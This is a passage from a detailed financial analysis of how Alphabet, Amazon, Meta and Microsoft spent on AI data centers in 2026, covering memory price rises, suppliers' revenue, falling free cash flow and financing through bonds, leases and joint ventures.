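By the end of October, Alphabet and Amazon had both said their capex would rise in 2027, but neither had given a figure. Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely, unless the AI industry deliberately slows down. Reaching that total would require spending to grow 35% to 39% from the 2026 guidance, about half the growth rate the companies planned for 2026.

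Much of that growth may have happened before 2027 begins. If the four companies spend $250 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 and keep up that pace, they will spend $1 trillion in 2027. If they spend $205 billion to $225 billion that quarter, the same pace would give $820 billion to $900 billion, and they would have to raise their spending again to reach $1 trillion.

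## What does the money buy, and how much of the increase is higher prices?

The four companies get less computing capacity for their money when equipment prices rise, and during 2026 the price of memory rose to about four times its level at the end of 2025. In April, Microsoft estimated how many dollars higher component prices would add to its spending. Its estimate implies that they account for about a third of its planned increase over 2025.

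### What goes into a data center

An AI server does most of its computing on GPUs or similar chips, while central processing units (CPUs) run ordinary software and pass work to those chips. Memory holds the data the processors are using, and solid-state drives (SSDs) store the rest. The data center needs heavy electrical equipment to distribute power and a cooling system to remove heat. Alphabet uses the term "technical infrastructure" for nearly all of this: its own TPUs, GPUs from Nvidia, networking equipment, and data centers that it mostly builds but sometimes leases.

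| Part | Examples | Type of asset |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | GPUs, TPUs, CPUs | short-lived |
| Memory and storage | memory chips and modules, SSDs | short-lived |
| Networking | switches, cables, network cards | mostly short-lived |
| Power and cooling | transformers, backup generators, chillers | long-lived |
| Buildings and land | server halls, sites | long-lived |

In each of the first two quarters of 2026, Microsoft spent roughly two thirds of its capex on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs, for a combined total of about $49 billion out of $72.9 billion. Similarly, servers and networking made up about 65% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter. Its total capex that quarter was $51.4 billion, so it spent at most about $33 billion on them.

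Directions on Microsoft reports that about half of Microsoft's $34.9 billion in capital spending in July to September 2025 went on processors and other short-lived equipment. By April to June 2026, quarterly spending on such equipment had risen from about $17 billion to $27 billion, while spending on long-lived assets had fallen from about $17 billion to $14 billion. The fall may be temporary, because a few large finance leases can change a quarter's figure.

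Higher prices explain some of the shift toward short-lived assets. If memory becomes more expensive, a company that puts the same servers in the same building will report that their share has grown. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said on the company's April call that the effect of prices "leans more to short-term assets".

None of the four companies publishes a full breakdown by component, so outsiders can't see how a server budget divides between processors and memory, or a property budget between land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment. The suppliers' accounts give a better idea of where the server money goes.

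### Who receives the money

Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, according to the news agency Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centers supplied about 93% of it, or $108 billion, equal to about half of the four companies' combined capital spending in the third quarter. The four companies' share of Nvidia's sales is unknown, because Nvidia also sells to other cloud companies, AI developers and governments.

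Nvidia kept $65.3 billion of its revenue as net income, or 56 cents of every dollar. A cloud company that designs its own chips can avoid paying some of that margin. Microsoft said in July that its own Maia 200 chip gave 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in its data centers. Microsoft also buys processors from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs.

The makers of DRAM, the standard type of working memory, took in more than Nvidia. Their combined revenue was $192.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), which cites the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce. The table, in billions of dollars, adds revenue figures from TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) and *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*.

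| DRAM maker | January–March | April–June | July–September | Share, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.3 | 61.0 | 72.8 | 37.8% |
| SK hynix | 28.0 | 38.6 | 55.3 | 28.7% |
| Micron | 21.8 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 20.6% |
| Others | 10.0 | 19.2 | 24.7 | 12.9% |
| Total | 97.0 | 154.7 | 192.6 | 100% |

These sales include memory for phones, PCs and cars as well as data centers. Adding them to Nvidia's revenue would also count some chips twice, because Nvidia buys memory and resells it in its GPUs.

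Almost all of the growth in DRAM revenue came from higher prices. The research firm Counterpoint, cited in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), found that revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, although the amount of memory shipped grew by only about 4%. At the previous year's average price, the quarter's memory would have cost about $44 billion instead of nearly $200 billion. Some of the difference reflects a move to better, more expensive chips, but most of it comes from higher prices for the same kind of memory.

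### Why memory prices rose

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of DRAM chips placed close to the processor so that data moves quickly between the memory and the processor. Manufacturers make HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same silicon wafers, but HBM uses more of the wafer for the same amount of memory. Unless a manufacturer expands, each additional wafer it uses for HBM leaves one fewer for ordinary memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) forecasts that HBM and another type of AI server memory will further squeeze the supply of ordinary server memory modules in 2027.

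At the same time, data centers needed more ordinary memory. AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, put more work on CPUs, and each CPU needs its own memory. According to Counterpoint, AI data centers used to have one CPU for every four GPUs, but now have one for every two and may soon have equal numbers. Each CPU in Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system also comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as the previous generation.

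Manufacturers could not expand quickly enough to meet both kinds of demand, and their stocks were already very low. A new cleanroom, the dust-free hall where a factory makes chips, takes several years to start large-scale production, according to GII Research. Counterpoint doesn't expect the main new factories to open until 2028. In 2026 manufacturers relied mainly on newer production methods that fit more memory onto each wafer.

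Three companies supplied 87% of the market, so customers had few alternatives. In June, TrendForce reported that cloud companies had become more willing to accept price increases and that other customers were following them to secure their supplies. This makes sense for a cloud company with customers waiting, because even a server full of expensive GPUs earns nothing without memory.

HBM started the shortage, but ordinary memory prices rose the most. TrendForce reports that HBM contract prices were falling in early 2026, and Counterpoint found that HBM's share of DRAM revenue shrank over the year even though HBM sales nearly doubled. Some manufacturers moved capacity from HBM back to DDR5, the current standard for ordinary memory, according to GII Research. Demand for ordinary servers must therefore explain much of the price rise, along with demand for AI chips.

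The next table shows the change in contract prices from the previous quarter. The 2025 figure is a forecast from TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). The second-quarter forecasts come from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026). The first-quarter figure for NAND flash, the type of chip in SSDs, comes from Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%*. The figures for the second half of 2026 are TrendForce's October estimates, as reported in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

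| Quarter | Ordinary DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | +18–23% | – |
| January–March 2026 | +93–98% | about +60% |
| April–June 2026 | +58–63% | +70–75% |
| July–September 2026 | +13–18% | +13–18% |
| October–December 2026 | +10–15% | +15–20% |

The four price increases in 2026, compounded, multiply the price of ordinary DRAM by 3.8 to 4.4 and that of NAND flash by 3.5 to 4. On average over the year, ordinary DRAM costs a little over three times as much as in the last quarter of 2025.

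The largest buyers do not pay the full price increase on everything. Several US cloud companies have signed multiyear contracts that limit how far suppliers can raise prices, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases; Server DRAM Contract Prices Expected to Rise* (2026). Evertiq reports that such limits cover nearly half of the memory customers buy. But after signing the contracts, North American cloud companies ordered more server memory, which was the main reason prices rose in the third quarter.

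### How much of the increase is higher prices

Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion plan, or 13%, to higher component prices. The same equipment and buildings would have cost about $165 billion at the old prices, so higher prices raised the total by about 15%. If the increase applies only to short-lived assets, which make up about two thirds of the plan, those assets cost about a quarter more than they would have.

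Higher prices account for a larger share of the increase in spending than of the total. Microsoft's April plan was about $75 billion, or 65%, above its 2025 spending. Without higher prices, the increase would have been $50 billion, or 43%, so about a third of the additional money buys no additional equipment.

This estimate could be too low for the year as a whole. Hood didn't say which earlier prices she was comparing with, and she gave no new estimate in her July outlook, even though contract prices were still rising. Apart from reclassifying leases, Microsoft left its budget unchanged in July. Unless it allowed in April for the later price increases, or its contracts protected it from them, the same budget now buys less.

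Meta gave less detail. It attributed most of its $10 billion increase in April to component prices and the rest to data centers for later years. Higher prices therefore account for $5 billion to $10 billion, or 4% to 7% of the midpoint of Meta's new range.

Meta's percentage covers only the change since its previous forecast, so it can't be compared directly with Microsoft's much larger one. Memory prices were already rising when Meta made that forecast, so the forecast probably included some of the increase. Alphabet and Amazon have not given a comparable figure for the year.

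If Microsoft's 13% applied to all four companies, higher prices would account for about $95 billion of the $725 billion, or 30% of the increase over 2025. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026) also concluded that supply constraints, particularly in memory, were forcing companies to raise their spending plans, but gave no amount.

TrendForce's estimates imply a much larger price effect. *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) puts memory at 47% of large cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If memory made up 47% of the four companies' spending and cost three times as much as before, price increases would account for about $227 billion of the $725 billion. That would be 72% of the increase over 2025, so much less of the increase would go to additional equipment.

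TrendForce's 47% share for memory is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft reported. If Microsoft's $25 billion was all for memory, and memory prices had tripled, its memory bill would be about $37 billion, or a fifth of its capex. Long-lived assets also take a third of capex, so a 47% share for memory would leave only about 20% for processors, networking and other server parts. TrendForce may be counting the HBM inside GPUs as memory, although the cloud companies pay Nvidia for it. Its sample is also broader, covering nine companies including Oracle and four Chinese firms, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* (2026).

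The 68% forecast for 2027 is even less plausible. According to Telecompaper, TrendForce forecast in October that the nine companies' capex would be $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. If the 68% forecast were right, their memory spending would have to grow by about $570 billion. But TrendForce's November forecasts, reported by 권 (2026) in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*, imply that worldwide sales of DRAM and NAND flash will grow by about $564 billion, so all other buyers combined would have to spend slightly less on memory than in 2026, despite higher prices.

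Microsoft's figure is the better guide because it comes from a buyer's own budget. As a reasonable rough estimate, higher prices account for 30% of the four companies' combined increase, though the true share is more likely to be somewhat above 30% than near 72%.

### Dollars spent and capacity gained

Microsoft added about as much data center capacity in the second quarter as in the first, roughly a gigawatt, but its capex rose from $31.9 billion to $41 billion. Hood had forecast that higher component prices would add about $5 billion to the second quarter's spending, more than half of the $9 billion increase.

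The comparison is only suggestive, because earlier spending paid for much of the capacity that opened in those quarters. Gigawatts also measure how much electricity a data center can use, and newer chips can do more computing with the same electricity. Software improvements also increase how much work the systems can do. Nadella said in July that Microsoft's systems could handle four times as much Copilot work as at the start of the year, an increase that did not come only from buying more servers.

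A dollar of capex may therefore buy more AI work in 2026 than it did in 2025, despite higher memory prices. But at the old prices, Microsoft could have bought about 15% more equipment for its $190 billion, with the same improvements in chips and software.

### The effect on PCs and phones

Memory makers have moved production from memory for consumer devices to memory for servers, which earns them more. The average price of LPDDR4X, an older type of phone memory, was set to rise by at least 70% to 75% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026). In July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) predicted higher retail prices for phones and laptops, and lower sales of both.

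Device makers are also giving customers less for their money. By October, PC brands were fitting mainstream models with smaller SSDs to save money, Evertiq reports. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), Counterpoint expects people in emerging markets to be among the most affected by rising phone prices because they are more likely to choose a phone by its price.

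The memory shortage that Microsoft's data centers help to cause also reduces the company's Windows revenue. In April, Hood forecast that revenue from Windows licences sold to PC makers would fall by a high-teens percentage in the next quarter, with about six points of the fall due to higher memory costs making PCs more expensive. It fell by only 5%, partly because manufacturers stocked up before component prices rose further. The stockpiling probably only delayed the decline. In July, Hood forecast that revenue from Windows licences and devices would fall by a high-teens percentage in the fiscal year to June 2027, again citing component costs as one reason.

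Large device makers can protect themselves with contracts, as cloud companies do. Apple and Samsung were close to a multi-year DRAM supply agreement starting in 2027, according to a Korean newspaper report cited by EconoTimes. Smaller customers have turned to suppliers of older types of memory, but prices for those are rising too. Sales at one such supplier, Taiwan's Nanya, rose 60% in the third quarter to $4.2 billion.

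### Will memory prices ease?

Price increases are slowing, but forecasters do not expect ordinary DRAM to become cheaper in 2027. In November, TrendForce forecast increases of 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two. At the end of 2027, DRAM would then cost 8% to 31% more than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of the year.

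Evertiq attributes the slowdown to price limits in long-term contracts and to PC and phone makers being unable to absorb much more. Neither adds memory to the market, so the slowdown is not a sign that supply has caught up with demand, although manufacturers are also gradually increasing production.

Forecasts of supply for the next few quarters conflict. TrendForce expects DRAM shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, but industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. Both could be right if Han's sources mean the supply left for customers without long-term contracts. A fall that large across the whole market is unlikely because manufacturers are adding capacity and prices are at a record high.

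SSD prices are the most likely to fall. 권 reports that Chinese cloud companies have cut their SSD orders for 2027 because they have too few GPUs and enough storage in stock. NAND flash production should grow by 25% to 30%, and TrendForce expects contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter, with declines spreading from the second. Chinese companies also cut their DRAM orders, but North American cloud companies quickly bought that supply.

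Even with prices rising more slowly, the cloud companies' memory costs will probably rise a lot in 2027, because the companies will pay the high prices of late 2026 for the whole year. At the midpoints of TrendForce's forecasts, ordinary DRAM will cost about 45% more on average in 2027 than in 2026. Contracts with price limits will reduce that increase for the largest buyers. Without such limits, a company that spends a fifth of its capex on memory would need a budget about 9% larger in 2027 just to buy the same equipment.

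## What has the spending done to free cash flow?

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each spent more on property and equipment than their operations generated in cash. Only Microsoft had cash left over. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the twelve months to September was $62.4 billion, according to Fitzgerald, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier. The total for the twelve months to June was still $150.6 billion, so more than half of the fall came in the third quarter.

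### How the companies calculate it

Microsoft's operating cash flow minus its cash spending on property and equipment was $15.8 billion in January to March 2026. That figure leaves out the $4.7 billion of finance leases that began in the quarter, because Microsoft had not yet paid for them. Deducting them in full would have left $11.1 billion.

Most of the later payments on those leases won't reduce free cash flow either, because accounting rules treat them as debt repayments. Rent on an operating lease does reduce free cash flow, because it lowers operating cash flow. Microsoft's reclassification of leases in July therefore lowers its reported capex when a lease starts but also lowers its free cash flow in later years, even though the rent is the same.

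When calculating free cash flow, Meta deducts the principal it repays on finance leases, while Amazon doesn't and also adds back what it receives from property sales and incentives. Amazon reported free cash flow of minus $17.2 billion in the first quarter, which would have been minus $18.6 billion under Meta's definition. That difference is small compared with the changes in free cash flow in 2026.

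Two other items can make a company's cash position look better than it is. Amazon's unpaid bills for property and equipment, which it has to pay later, grew by $9.9 billion in the first quarter, according to Amazon (2026). Free cash flow also leaves out purchases of other companies or stakes in them. Amazon spent $39.8 billion on acquisitions, private investments and similar items in the first half of the year.

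### The fall at each company

The table shows quarterly free cash flow in billions of dollars, using each company's own definition. The latest figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese review of the October results. The 2025 figures for Amazon and Microsoft are estimates based on twelve-month totals.

| Company | July–September 2025 | January–March 2026 | July–September 2026 |
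|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 24.5 | 10.1 | −9.1 |
| Amazon | about 1 | −17.2 | −33.5 |
| Meta | 10.6 | 12.4 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | about 26 | 15.8 | 18.6 |
| Total | about 62 | 21.1 | −26.1 |

Amazon reports free cash flow as the sum of the last four quarters, which evens out seasonal swings at a retailer that takes in much of its cash around Christmas. The figure was already falling before 2026, from $47.7 billion in September 2024 to $25.9 billion in March 2025. It fell to $1.2 billion in March 2026, minus $7.6 billion in June and minus $42.4 billion in September, according to Amazon (2026).

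The drop between June and September probably looks worse than it was. In most large countries, Amazon held its Prime Day sale in June rather than in July, as it did in 2025, so it would have taken shoppers' money in the second quarter and paid many of its suppliers in the third. The twelve months to June also included two Prime Days, which made that figure look better.

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026. The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026) mentions an outflow of $5.9 billion, which matches that quarter. Free cash flow over the twelve months to September was $19.7 billion, 73% less than a year before, and was positive only because of about $24.5 billion from the last quarter of 2025. For the first nine months of 2026, it was minus $4.8 billion.

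Alphabet will very probably end 2026 with negative free cash flow. Its guidance leaves $63 billion to $73 billion of capex for the fourth quarter. Its operations brought in about $52 billion in the same quarter of 2025, and would bring in $59 billion this time if that grew 13%, as it did over the first nine months. Free cash flow would then be minus $4 billion to minus $14 billion for the quarter and minus $9 billion to minus $19 billion for the year.

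Meta's operating cash flow barely changed, from $32.2 billion in the first quarter to $32.8 billion in the third. Its capex rose from $19.8 billion to $34.9 billion, which explains the whole fall in free cash flow.

Microsoft's free cash flow stayed positive but was about $7 billion lower than a year earlier. Late deliveries kept its capex about $5 billion below plan in the third quarter, but even if Microsoft had paid that $5 billion in cash, its free cash flow would have been more than $13 billion. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide among the biggest AI spenders. Part of that divide comes from Microsoft's heavy use of leases, which spread its payments over many years.

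### How much of the fall is due to AI

Higher capex explains all of the fall in free cash flow at Amazon, as it does at Meta. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon's operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion to $168.3 billion, but its net purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion. Amazon attributes the increase in purchases primarily to AI, but businesses other than AWS also contributed, since AWS accounted for only about two thirds of capex in the third quarter.

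Alphabet's free cash flow in the third quarter was $33.5 billion lower than a year earlier. Higher capex accounts for $27.4 billion of that drop, and lower operating cash flow accounts for the other $6.1 billion. Operating cash flow fell 13% to $42.3 billion even though operating income rose 30%.

Alphabet told investors that, besides capex, a European Commission fine and a growing stock of TPU systems for sale had reduced its free cash flow. The fine cost $5.2 billion, according to 王, and Rijo reports that Alphabet put $3.2 billion into inventory during the quarter. Without the fine and the inventory spending, operating cash flow would have risen by about 5%, and free cash flow would have been slightly below zero. The fine is unrelated to AI and shouldn't recur every quarter.

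Alphabet's AI spending also includes TPU systems it plans to sell, which count as inventory rather than capex. Its total inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. If customers take delivery as planned, Alphabet will recover the money spent on these systems much sooner than it would recover the cost of a data center. But inventory could keep using cash for some time, because a growing hardware business needs more stock.

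### How profits can rise while free cash flow falls

Amazon's free cash flow was minus $7.7 billion in the second quarter, even though its net income more than tripled from a year earlier to $62.6 billion. The table, in billions of dollars, uses the cash flow statement from Amazon (2026).

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net income | 62.6 |
| Non-operating gains, mainly on Anthropic | −53.4 |
| Depreciation and amortization | +20.0 |
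| Deferred taxes | +17.7 |
| Stock-based pay | +6.0 |
| Changes in inventory, bills and other short-term items | −7.6 |
| **Operating cash flow** | **45.4** |
| Property and equipment, net of sales and incentives | −53.1 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−7.7** |

The largest adjustment is for gains on investments, mainly Amazon's stake in Anthropic. These gains increased Amazon's profit but brought in no cash because it hadn't sold the shares. Depreciation, the share of an asset's cost charged against profit each year, is adjusted in the opposite direction because it lowers profit without using cash. When capex grows as fast as it did in 2026, companies spend far more cash on it than they record as depreciation.

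Deferred taxes are taxes that Amazon has charged against profit but doesn't have to pay yet. Some are presumably on the Anthropic gains, because companies normally pay tax on such gains only when they sell the investment. Others probably come from a US law of July 2025, which lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately and depreciate eligible capital spending faster for tax purposes (Alphabet, 2025). Amazon paid $4.0 billion of income tax in the first half of 2026, down from $5.6 billion a year earlier.

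Free cash flow would have fallen further under the old tax rules. The new law mostly delays tax, because a company that deducts the cost of a server today can't deduct it again later. If capex stops growing, these deductions will shrink and tax payments will rise, offsetting some of the improvement in free cash flow.

Large legal costs can also affect profit and cash at different times. Alphabet charged a $3.5 billion European fine against its profit in the third quarter of 2025, which made its profit growth a year later look stronger. Without the charge, operating income would have risen about 17% instead of 30%.

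A legal settlement hurt Meta's profit more than its cash flow in the third quarter. The $9.89 billion charge was the main reason operating income fell 37%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Operating cash flow still rose by about 9%, which suggests that Meta hadn't yet paid most of the settlement. Those payments will reduce free cash flow in later quarters.

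### Early payment or loss of financial strength

Negative free cash flow can mean that a company is spending now to earn revenue later, and Amazon is a good example. Its operating cash flow grew 29% over the year to September, and its third-quarter operating margin of 13.9% was the highest it had ever reported. Its free cash flow was negative because it chose to invest more than its existing business brought in.

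Amazon plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. If its purchases grew 35%, roughly the rate needed for the four companies' combined spending to reach $1 trillion, and its operating cash flow grew 29% again, free cash flow would fall to about minus $67 billion. If purchases instead stayed at the past year's level of about $211 billion, operating cash flow would have to grow 25% to cover them, which would take less than a year at its recent growth rate.

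Amazon could reverse that fall quickly by cutting its capex sharply, but its revenue growth might slow a year or two later. Much of the recent rise in its operating cash flow came from AWS, which needs new data centers to keep growing.

On the less favorable reading, the companies are giving up a financial cushion they may need. S&P Global researchers quoted by CFO Dive see the key risk as "the transition from cash to debt-funded investment before returns validate the spending". A company that borrows to build data centers owes interest and repayments whether or not customers arrive, while one that uses cash from its operations risks only money it already has.

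Much of the spending will also recur. If 60% of the roughly $730 billion planned for 2026 goes on equipment that lasts six years, replacing it at the same prices would cost about $73 billion a year, more than the four companies' combined free cash flow over the past twelve months. Better chips may reduce the cost of replacing the same computing capacity, but competition may force the companies to replace equipment sooner.

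None of the four is close to running out of cash. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta had more than $82 billion in cash and marketable securities, which would cover a shortfall like the third quarter's for more than nine years. Phillips is more concerned about the AI boom as a whole, which he says now depends on investors' willingness to fund it.

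Zhang Yi, chief executive of the Chinese consultancy iiMedia Research, told 王 that the danger of negative free cash flow depends on whether a company has real orders, can turn them into revenue, and still has access to funding. By that standard, the early-payment reading was more convincing in October for Amazon and Alphabet, whose cloud businesses were growing quickly. That reading is harder to judge for Meta, which has no comparable outside orders for its data centers. It weakens for all three if capex keeps growing faster than operating cash flow for several more years.

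### When free cash flow may recover

The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings doesn't expect free cash flow to recover until 2029. Its August report, *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), forecast negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 for the four, Oracle and SpaceX. The agency's models are generally based on 2028 being the turning point, with revenue growing faster and capex growing more slowly.

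An earlier, more optimistic report, apparently also from S&P, forecast that free cash flow would start recovering in 2027 or 2028, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026). The report covered the four companies and Oracle, and put their capex at about $750 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion by 2029. The August forecast, which adds SpaceX, has capex passing $1.3 trillion by 2027. The expected recovery moved later as the spending forecasts rose, so it could be delayed again if the companies raise their plans for 2027.

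S&P's August forecast already looks too pessimistic about Microsoft. S&P expects all six companies to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026, but Microsoft generated $34.4 billion of free cash flow in the first and third quarters alone. S&P may deduct items that Microsoft doesn't, such as some lease costs. If the two measures are similar, the forecast would be right only if Microsoft had a very large outflow in the fourth quarter.

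Free cash flow can recover while capex is still rising, provided operating cash flow rises by more dollars each year. The later part of the forecast assumes this will happen, which nobody can test yet. Over the past year, Amazon's capex rose by more than twice as many dollars as its operating cash flow. A recovery in 2028 therefore requires much slower growth in capex, much faster growth in cash from customers, or some of both.

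### Buybacks and dividends

Companies often use free cash flow to buy back their own shares, which leaves each remaining shareholder with a larger part of the company. Rijo reports that Alphabet bought back no shares in the third quarter, although it had bought some back a year earlier. It sold $12.4 billion of new shares instead. Meta had paused its buybacks earlier in 2026, according to cryptonewz's *Hyperscalers’ Free Cash Flow Dips as AI Arms Race Hits Balance Sheets* (2026), a report on a cryptocurrency news site.

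Stopping buybacks saves cash, but stock-based pay then shrinks each existing shareholder's part of the company. Alphabet recorded $8.6 billion of this pay in the third quarter. It doesn't reduce free cash flow because employees receive shares rather than cash, but it adds to the number of shares, which buybacks used to offset. Alphabet's sale of new shares shrinks existing shareholders' part further.

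Microsoft returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks in each of the first and third quarters, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). That was 65% of its free cash flow in the first quarter and 55% in the third, so its operations generated enough cash to cover both its capex and its shareholder payments.

Amazon's cash flow statements list no dividends or buybacks in the two years to June 2026, so it could not cut them to help close its much larger shortfall.

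## How is the spending financed beyond operating cash?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft sold a little over $200 billion of bonds between January and October 2026, more than a quarter of their capital spending guidance for the year. They have also signed leases that commit them to nearly $1 trillion in future rent on data centers that haven't opened yet, and Alphabet has sold new shares. The table shows who would take the loss under each arrangement if too few customers paid for the computing power.

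| Source of funds | Who provides the money | Who owns the asset | Who takes the loss | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reserves | the company | the company | its shareholders | lower cash and securities |
| New shares | new shareholders | the company | old and new shareholders | equity |
| Bonds | bond investors | the company | its shareholders, and bondholders if the whole company fails | debt |
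| Leases | a developer and its lenders | the developer | the tenant during the lease, the developer afterwards | a footnote, then a lease liability |
| Joint ventures | outside investors, lenders and the company | the venture | as with a lease, but the company shares the owners' loss | an investment, plus the lease |

### Cash reserves and new shares

A company that pays from its reserves doesn't have to borrow, and its shareholders bear the whole risk. Some of those reserves may also have gone to shareholders in 2026. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, counts the four companies together with Oracle, a software company that also rents out data centers. The five companies' capex exceeded their operating cash flow by $14 billion in the first nine months, yet they paid shareholders $50.6 billion in dividends and buybacks. The payouts had to come from reserves,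 borrowing or share sales, although Microsoft covered its own from operations.

Alphabet's June share offering of about $85 billion equals roughly 2.5% of its market value at the end of October. Selling shares suits a company that doesn't know when its revenue will arrive, because it doesn't have to pay the buyers interest or return their money.

### Bonds

A bond is a loan that a company divides into tradable pieces and sells to investors such as insurers and pension funds. Alphabet and Microsoft sold unsecured notes, so the buyers have no claim on any particular data center. They depend on the company as a whole for repayment, and Alphabet could repay them from its advertising revenue even if some of its data centers stood empty.

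The four companies and Oracle sold $182.0 billion of notes in the US in 2026, up from $93.3 billion in 2025 and less than $17 billion in 2024, according to *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026). The large deals Atkins lists, plus $20 billion of dollar notes that Alphabet (2026) reports for the first quarter, add up to exactly this total, so it can be divided by company. Oracle's share is $25 billion, and the table shows the rest in billions of dollars, with estimates for other currencies.

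| Company | Dollar notes | Notes in other currencies |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 62 | about 16 |
| Alphabet | 45 | about 35 |
| Meta | 25 | – |
| Microsoft | 25 | – |
| Total | 157 | about 51 |

Amazon made the largest sale, $37 billion on 10 March, and sold €14.5 billion of notes overseas the same week. The next table gives the terms of some other deals. Alphabet's rates and maturities are averages for all the notes it sold in each currency in the first half of the year.

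| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Years to maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, US dollars | $20.0 billion | 4.80% | 15 |
| Alphabet, sterling | £5.5 billion | 5.31% | 31 |
| Alphabet, euros | €9.0 billion | 3.90% | 13 |
| Alphabet, Canadian dollars | C$8.5 billion | 4.35% | 15 |
| Microsoft, October | part of $25 billion | 5.20% | 5 |
| Microsoft, October | part of $25 billion | 5.55% | 10 |
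| Microsoft, October | part of $25 billion | 6.25% | 30 |

Alphabet also borrowed in Swiss francs at 1.06% and in yen at 2.65%. Those rates mostly reflect low interest rates in Switzerland and Japan, so they don't mean that lenders there consider Alphabet safer.

Some of Alphabet's sterling notes mature in 2126, but a server lasts about six years, so Alphabet will owe interest on the notes long after it has scrapped the equipment. The long maturities also mean it will seldom have to find new lenders. Only $2.0 billion of its $101.1 billion of long-term debt at the end of June was due within a year.

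Bond sales are a poor measure of how much AI spending depends on debt, because companies can use the money for other purposes. So far, Alphabet has raised far more than its data centers required. Its free cash flow for the first nine months was only slightly negative, yet it sold about $80 billion of bonds. It paid $29.5 billion for the security company Wiz in March, and much of the remainder presumably went into other investments and reserves for later bills. Microsoft can also use its bond money for buybacks, acquisitions or old debt as well as capex, according to 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)终于动用债券市场* (2026).

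### Leases

When a large technology company agrees to lease a planned data center, the developer can borrow against the rent. The tenant normally has to pay that rent for the full term, even if it has no use for the building. Once the lease ends, the developer and any lenders it still owes bear the risk that nobody else will pay a similar price for the site.

The amounts have grown quickly. Meta's unstarted leases rose from $182.9 billion at the end of March (*Commitments and Contingencies*, 2026, a note in Meta's accounts) to about $279 billion in June (BTW Media) and $355.7 billion in September (Sean, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, 2026). Microsoft signed $130 billion of leases in a single quarter (The Irish Times, *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases*, 2026). Alphabet's total grew from $85.2 billion in June to $130.5 billion in September.

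Adding Amazon's $164.9 billion and Microsoft's June figure of $329.1 billion brings the four companies' unstarted leases to about $980 billion. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) gives about $1.3 trillion including Oracle. These totals include rent due over many years, so they overstate the burden compared with a debt due today. For example, if the four companies paid $980 billion in equal installments over 15 years, the payments would be worth about $655 billion today at a 5.5% interest rate.

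Leasing moves construction costs to the developer, but the tenant still has to choose a building years before it knows what equipment will go inside. BTW Media points out that Meta could end up with a site that doesn't suit later servers, which may need more power and different cooling. A late grid connection could also delay the opening. Who pays for the delay depends on contract terms that Meta does not disclose in aggregate.

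### Meta's joint ventures in Louisiana and Texas

Meta owns 20% of its two joint ventures. Outside investors and any lenders to the ventures will supply $32.8 billion of the expected $41 billion cost. Meta will also be a tenant, paying rent from 2028 in Texas and from 2029 in Louisiana, according to Fitzgerald.

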